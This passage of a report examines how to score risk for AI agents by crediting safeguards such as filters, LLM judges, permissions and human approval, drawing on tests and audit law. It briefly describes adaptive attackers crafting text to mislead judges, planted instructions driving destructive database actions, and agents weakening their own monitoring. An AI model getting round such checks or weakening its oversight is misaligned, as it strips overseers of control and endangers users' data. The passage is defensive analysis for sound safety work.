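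*Recursive Governance* models dependence between agents rather than between safeguards. The company draws a graph of which agents rely on each other's output. If an agent fails its tests, the system blocks every agent that relies on it, directly or indirectly. In a simulation with 17 agents, a failure of the trading agent blocked six others and left ten running. Mitigation credits need this kind of reasoning. A company could add the judge, the monitor and the model behind them to the graph, which would then show that a fault in the model affects both safeguards.

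The proposal also requires the company to suspend an agent when a provider releases a new version of the agent's underlying model, a change the company doesn't control. The agent stays suspended until it passes its tests again, with no exceptions in Tiers 1 and 2. A similar rule for LLM judges could cover silent substitutions like the one in Yang's tests.

### Scores without a track record

Little published evidence shows whether agents with low scores cause less harm. OWASP's ten examples are scenarios, Satta Chiris and Mishra describe one illustrative case, and *Recursive Governance* relies on a simulation with synthetic data and no language model. These examples show that the formulas give the intended results, but they don't establish that those results are correct.

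CORTEX is the scheme most closely tied to real events. Muhammad and colleagues set each vulnerability's likelihood by how often it appeared in more than 1,200 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures. These counts depend on what people notice and report. For example, excessive trust caused by an AI's interface got a likelihood of zero, perhaps because it is rarely recorded as an incident in its own right. The incidents cannot serve as an independent test of the scores because they were used to set them.

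Another approach is to leave defences out of the total and rate them separately. In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) score 100 agents on how easily someone could compromise them, how much damage would follow and how effective their defences are. Buyers can then decide how far to trust the defence rating. The project comes from Adversa AI, a security company with a commercial interest in buyers worrying about weak defences.

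### When limited ability keeps the risk low

Developers of the most capable models generally justify their risk judgments with written arguments instead of points. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon. Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The conclusion is often a label such as "low", which resembles a risk class, but no table lists how many steps each safeguard lowers the risk.

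Outside reviewers do not always accept such arguments. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, concluded in its original review of that section that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk may still have been very low.

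According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its next report. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous content, which it had not noticed for eleven months. It then retroactively revised one of its ratings for chemical and biological risks. Anyone who assessed the classifiers from their design during those months would have given credit for protection that was partly missing.

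A developer can also rate a risk as low because its models lack the ability to cause serious harm. In a credit scheme, the initial risk would then already be low, so the rating would depend little on credit for safeguards. This reasoning is sound only until the models improve.

It is also becoming harder to show that models' abilities are limited. According to the blog post, Anthropic was less sure of its rating for automated research because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. A test can no longer show such limits once every new model gets nearly full marks, so safeguards will have to justify more of the rating.

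## What rules would a credit scheme for AI agents need?

The more an agent's risk rating relies on safeguards, the more the rules for crediting them matter. A scheme for AI agents could keep the tenfold steps of the drone method but would need to be stricter about what earns a step. Each of the seven rules below responds to a failure that has occurred in another industry or in tests of agents, and each has a drawback.

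### Credit the tested stack

Under this rule, the applicant runs the same dangerous actions through all the gates together, and the stack earns points based only on its joint miss rate. This prevents applicants from adding up credits for gates that miss the same actions. In Yang's tests, adding credits would have given two points to a pair of judges whose joint miss rate justified 1.3.

The test also has to include the agent's own mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio for measuring whether a checker is independent of the model it checks:

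ρ = miss rate on the agent's own mistakes ÷ miss rate on mistakes from other sources

A ρ of 1 indicates independence. Suppose the LLM judge misses 10% of the destructive statements that engineers wrote for a test, but 30% of those the database agent wrote. Then ρ is 3, and the judge should get 0.5 points instead of 1. Ghanem would give no weight to a checker built on the same model as the agent, however many copies the company runs. Using a different vendor is weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes start from the same base model. The paper reports no new experiment, and Ghanem presents these claims as hypotheses to test.

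Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, also avoid assuming independence. They require three conditions for safety: the agent's plan follows the user's intent and the rules, the surroundings are ones in which it may act, and the action stays within safe limits as it runs. Then

chance that all three hold = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

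Here p₂ is the chance that the second condition holds when the first does, and p₃ is the chance that the third holds when the other two do. The formula looks like the one for a stack of gates.

But the system is safe only if all three of these layers hold, so a scoring form should not treat them as backups for one another. A check that the nightly archive copy has finished, for example, does not make up for a judge that misreads the engineer's request. Suppose each layer fails 5% of the time. When all three must hold, the system is unsafe 14.3% of the time if failures are independent and 5% of the time if they always coincide. If instead any one of three gates could stop a dangerous action, 1 in 8,000 would get through with independent failures and 1 in 20 with failures that always coincide. Shared faults therefore reduce risk in the first arrangement and greatly increase it in the second.

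If nobody has tested the gates together, the stack can safely get the same credit as its best gate, because the stack's miss rate can't exceed that gate's own.

The main drawback is that credit applies to a combination, so a vendor can't sell a single gate with a fixed number of points. A customer choosing among five filters and five judges has 25 pairs to consider. The test set also loses its value once developers can tune their gates to it, so Ghanem recommends keeping it secret and changing it regularly. Bensalem and colleagues warn that each step in an agent's run depends on earlier steps. Three hundred statements from one long session are therefore weaker evidence than 300 from separate sessions.

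### Credit nothing without evidence

One British fuel depot took credit for leak detectors it had not installed. A scheme can prevent this by starting the credit for every mitigation at zero, as OWASP does in its scoring system for agents.

The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a whole deployment. Under the draft, a bank states how autonomously an agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. If the bank leaves the fallback, the limits on actions or the controls unspecified, the agent is "unprofiled", and nobody can claim that it is reliable. Each of the four parts then gets a level of evidence. At Level 1 the bank relies on its own documents and settings, at Level 2 it tests the agent itself, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs the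 tests. The agent's overall level is the lowest of the four, so strong evidence about its permissions cannot offset weak evidence about human supervision.

This rule would change scores most for human approval. Hsu and colleagues would reclassify an agent as more autonomous if the logs show that people accept its proposals by reflex. They look at how long reviewers take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. They also suggest planting harmless but wrong proposals and intercepting them before they take effect. Ghanem adds that reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

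To show with 95% confidence that an engineer misses fewer than 1 dangerous request in 10, the company would have to plant 29 such requests, and the engineer would have to catch them all. If the engineer missed one, they would have to catch 45 out of 46. At one planted request per working day, the 29-request test takes about six weeks. Staff may also worry that managers will use the results against them, and Hsu and colleagues call for safeguards against that.

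A more serious drawback is that useful safeguards may earn no credit because they are hard to test, and a company might then drop them. The scheme can avoid this by requiring a safeguard without crediting it. Drone regulators did this when they removed the credit for having an emergency response plan but still required operators to have one.

### Cap the total

SORA, British nuclear regulators and the Basel Committee all limit how far mitigations or models can lower a risk figure. Tests of AI agents show why a credit scheme for them needs a cap too. If requests for human review count as misses, adding the separate credits for Yang's largest stack, a rule layer and four judges, would give 4.4 points. Together the five layers missed 2 of 560 dangerous actions, which is worth 2.4 points.

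The size of the test also limits how much credit it can support. Even a perfect result on 560 actions would support only about 2.3 points at 95% confidence, so a cap of two points for all the gates together is about as high as tests of this size can justify. A regulator could raise the cap for applicants who run larger tests.

More layers can also do harm. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, warn that overlapping safety systems add cost and complexity and can introduce new ways to fail, as at Three Mile Island. A cap on credit discourages excess layers, but it also gives an excellent stack the same credit as a good one, so a company with an excellent stack can't improve its score by making the stack better.

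### Treat limits on reach separately

Limits on an agent's reach, such as narrow permissions, a network block or a delay on deletions, work even when a dangerous action looks harmless. Gates missed damage hidden inside a script because the action looked harmless.

Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important criterion for how much autonomy to allow, because it "converts an error into a cost". An accountable person would define in advance a set of bounded actions that the company can undo quickly enough. The agent could take these actions at machine speed, while any other action would wait for approval or be unavailable.

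Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, from reading data to creating other agents, largely by how hard they are to undo. Judging by actions alone, they rate an unsupervised agent that reads data as less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. Their scale leaves out data leaks caused by security flaws, although they separately record how sensitive the agent's data are. The database company should therefore score limits on deletion separately from limits on leaks.

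The simplest way to count these limits is to lower the agent's starting class, since an agent with less reach is doing a less dangerous job. A separate credit also works, as long as the company doesn't use both.

Limits make the agent less useful, and someone has to maintain them. They also have to exist in the running system. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a policy that allows only reading while the agent's credential also permits writing. Limits on groups of agents are even harder to assess. If one agent retrieves data, another prepares a payment and a third submits it, the group can move money in a way that isn't apparent from any single agent's permissions.

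### Let credit lapse

The model behind a judge can change without notice, as it did in Yang's tests. Any credit given for the judge should then lapse, because it was based on a different model.

In the two worked examples from Hsu and colleagues, the bank's claim lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. Changes that would normally void it include a new setting, a more consequential type of action, wider access, the loss of a critical control, and a new model that could alter the behaviour the bank tested. Smaller changes may require repeating only some of the tests. Ghanem also wants new measurements whenever the model changes, as do Bensalem and colleagues.

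To apply the rule, a company would have to log which model answered each call and treat the credit as expired if the model was unexpected. The time limit is for changes that nobody has noticed. It might have helped with the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, but only if one of the monthly tests had covered the missing protection.

Retesting a human reviewer takes much more work than retesting a filter, and large organisations have many agents. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, where 20,000 employees are building agents on one internal platform. They propose testing the platform's limits once and letting every agent on it inherit the result. This saves a lot of work, but if the claim about the platform's limits turns out to be false, every claim that rests on it becomes void at the same time.

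### Exclude the highest classes

SORA does not cover operations whose final class is above 7. A scheme for agents needs a similar limit because the arithmetic doesn't work for the worst outcomes. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. The calculated risk would then stay infinite after any number of tenfold reductions.

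Ghanem reserves certain decisions for people whatever the agent's score, including changing what the agent is supposed to do, replacing a model, switching off a control and accepting the remaining risk. Under this rule, no amount of credit would have let OpenAI's agents weaken their own monitoring.

Excluding specific actions instead of whole agents preserves more of the agents' benefits. Ghanem would let a security agent attack an isolated copy of a system within set limits, but would require a person to approve each live target. Banning the whole agent would give up benefits such as finding software flaws. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws.

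Applicants just above any boundary are also tempted to understate the danger. The exclusion should therefore depend on the risk class before mitigations, and on facts an outsider can check, such as which databases the agent can write to.

### Have an outsider score

Boeing's staff did much of the certification work on their own aircraft, and German banks estimated the risk of their own loans. By contrast, a new Illinois law requires independent audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York already had safety laws for such developers, but neither required these audits.

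The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

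A credit scheme could adopt these rules on conflicts of interest, but the law does not create such a scheme. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks and assesses the developer's internal controls, but does not assign a risk class to any deployment. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law does not cover a company that runs a database agent on someone else's model.

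The developer still chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, as the rating agencies did, even if no single payment depends on the findings. A regulator could weaken this incentive by assigning auditors itself.

Expertise is scarce as well. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says roughly a year and a half is left to build it. A company with forty agents could hardly pay for an outside assessment of each one. It makes sense to reserve outside assessments for the higher classes and for claims of several points, as SORA does for high robustness, and to check a random sample of the rest.

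### The database agent, scored twice

This example mixes invented and measured figures. The database agent starts in class 6, and each point lowers its class by one.

| Mitigation | One point each | Under the rules, ordinary mistakes | Under the rules, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule filter and LLM judge | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Engineer's approval | 1 | 0 | 0 |
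| Total | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Final class | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The simple form puts the agent in class 2 and the stricter rules put it in class 4, so their estimates of the remaining risk differ by a factor of a hundred. With a cap of three points, the simple form would have put the agent in class 3, which is still too low.

The agent gets the point for its permissions if the company replays varied destructive statements through the agent's account and the database rejects at least nine in ten. The accounts that Kaya and colleagues tested on PostgreSQL and MySQL might well fail this test, because they allowed the agent to delete rows. If they did, the agent would end up in class 5.

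For the filter and the judge, the illustration uses Yang's joint miss rate of 1.3%, which is worth 1.9 points, rounded down to one. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the data do not establish two full points. One point is also fairly well supported for unfamiliar actions. Of the 87 actions from areas outside the filter's default rules, the filter and a judge together missed between 1 and 7, depending on the judge and on how Yang counted requests for review. That is at most 8%, although 87 cases are too few to rule out a true rate above 10%.

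The company would still have to run its own test. The test should use only statements that the permissions let through, because the gates add no protection against statements that are already blocked. If most of the remaining statements are row deletions that look like routine cleanup, the gates could do much worse than 1.3%.

The engineer's approval earns nothing because nobody has measured it. The company should keep it anyway and start planting test requests.

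Yang's test didn't include an adaptive attacker, so the score changes if the agent faces one. Such an attacker can word an action so that no rule matches it and include text designed to mislead the judge. The gates therefore lose their point of credit until a skilled team has tried to get past them together. The permissions keep their point unless the attacker finds another route, such as a stray access token, which would put the agent back in class 6.

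The starting class may also be too low. If planted instructions raise destructive attempts from ten a year to ten a day, the frequency rises 365-fold, or by between two and three classes. The agent would then start above class 7 and would get no credits under a scheme that excluded such agents.

### Alternatives to credits

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. For the database agent, it could explain why no stray token can reach the storage volume and why the filter and the judge are unlikely to miss the same things. A safety case is a good choice for the agents a credit scheme excludes because it can deal with such details better than a table of points, which has to treat many deployments alike.

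Feakins and colleagues criticise the way AI researchers have adapted safety cases. In many of these cases, the researchers focus on the moment of deployment and argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe because of the decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. Safety engineers also try to remove a hazard before resorting to controls. A credit scheme that mainly rewards safeguards added around a finished agent gives too little credit for safe development decisions and for removing hazards.

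Safety cases are worse than credits for comparing agents. They can be very long, two good ones may have little in common, and a reviewer needs time and expertise to find the weak step in either. Under British practice, the owner of a risk may accept what remains once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which leaves a lot to judgement. A safety case can also become what critics call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues think a graded scheme equivalent to safety integrity levels could be useful for frontier AI, despite long-standing reservations about those levels.

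Gutfraind and Bier would often manage risk without using probabilities. They draw on a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from nuclear safety, aviation, medicine and other fields. For example, a designer can store copies of data in several places, make a system stop safely when something looks wrong, or require an experienced colleague to evaluate each new operator. These measures can help against hazards that nobody has listed or scored. In an earlier project to reduce false output from a language model, reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the task. The team had already considered or adopted another 31%.

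This approach works better than credits when a technology is so new that any number would be a guess. But it doesn't measure how much a strategy helps, so a company can't tell when it has done enough or which of its agents needs attention first. Gutfraind and Bier expect that probabilistic methods may become more cost-effective as data accumulate.

A fully quantitative model adds up every harmful event:

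annual risk = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

Each f is how often an event happens in a year, and each c is what it costs. Suppose the database agent attempts ten destructive statements a year, the permissions let through 1 in 10, and the gates miss 1.3% of those. If each deletion costs $5 million, the expected loss is $65,000 a year, and a safeguard that would prevent all of it for $100,000 a year is not worth buying. At a miss rate of 2.6%, the upper end of Yang's range, the expected loss is $130,000 and the safeguard is worth buying. The agent is in class 4 either way, so the credit scheme doesn't help with this decision. The model does help, but its result depends on a miss rate that nobody knows precisely enough.

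Gutfraind and Bier consider such models useful when the possible outcomes are clear and the main difficulty is estimating their probabilities. They think the models are impractical for systems built on language models, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong and attackers adapt to the defences. The sum would leave out a deletion through a stray token until someone thought to include it. A credit scheme can miss the same event, but readers are less likely to assume that coarse classes cover every risk than that a dollar figure does.
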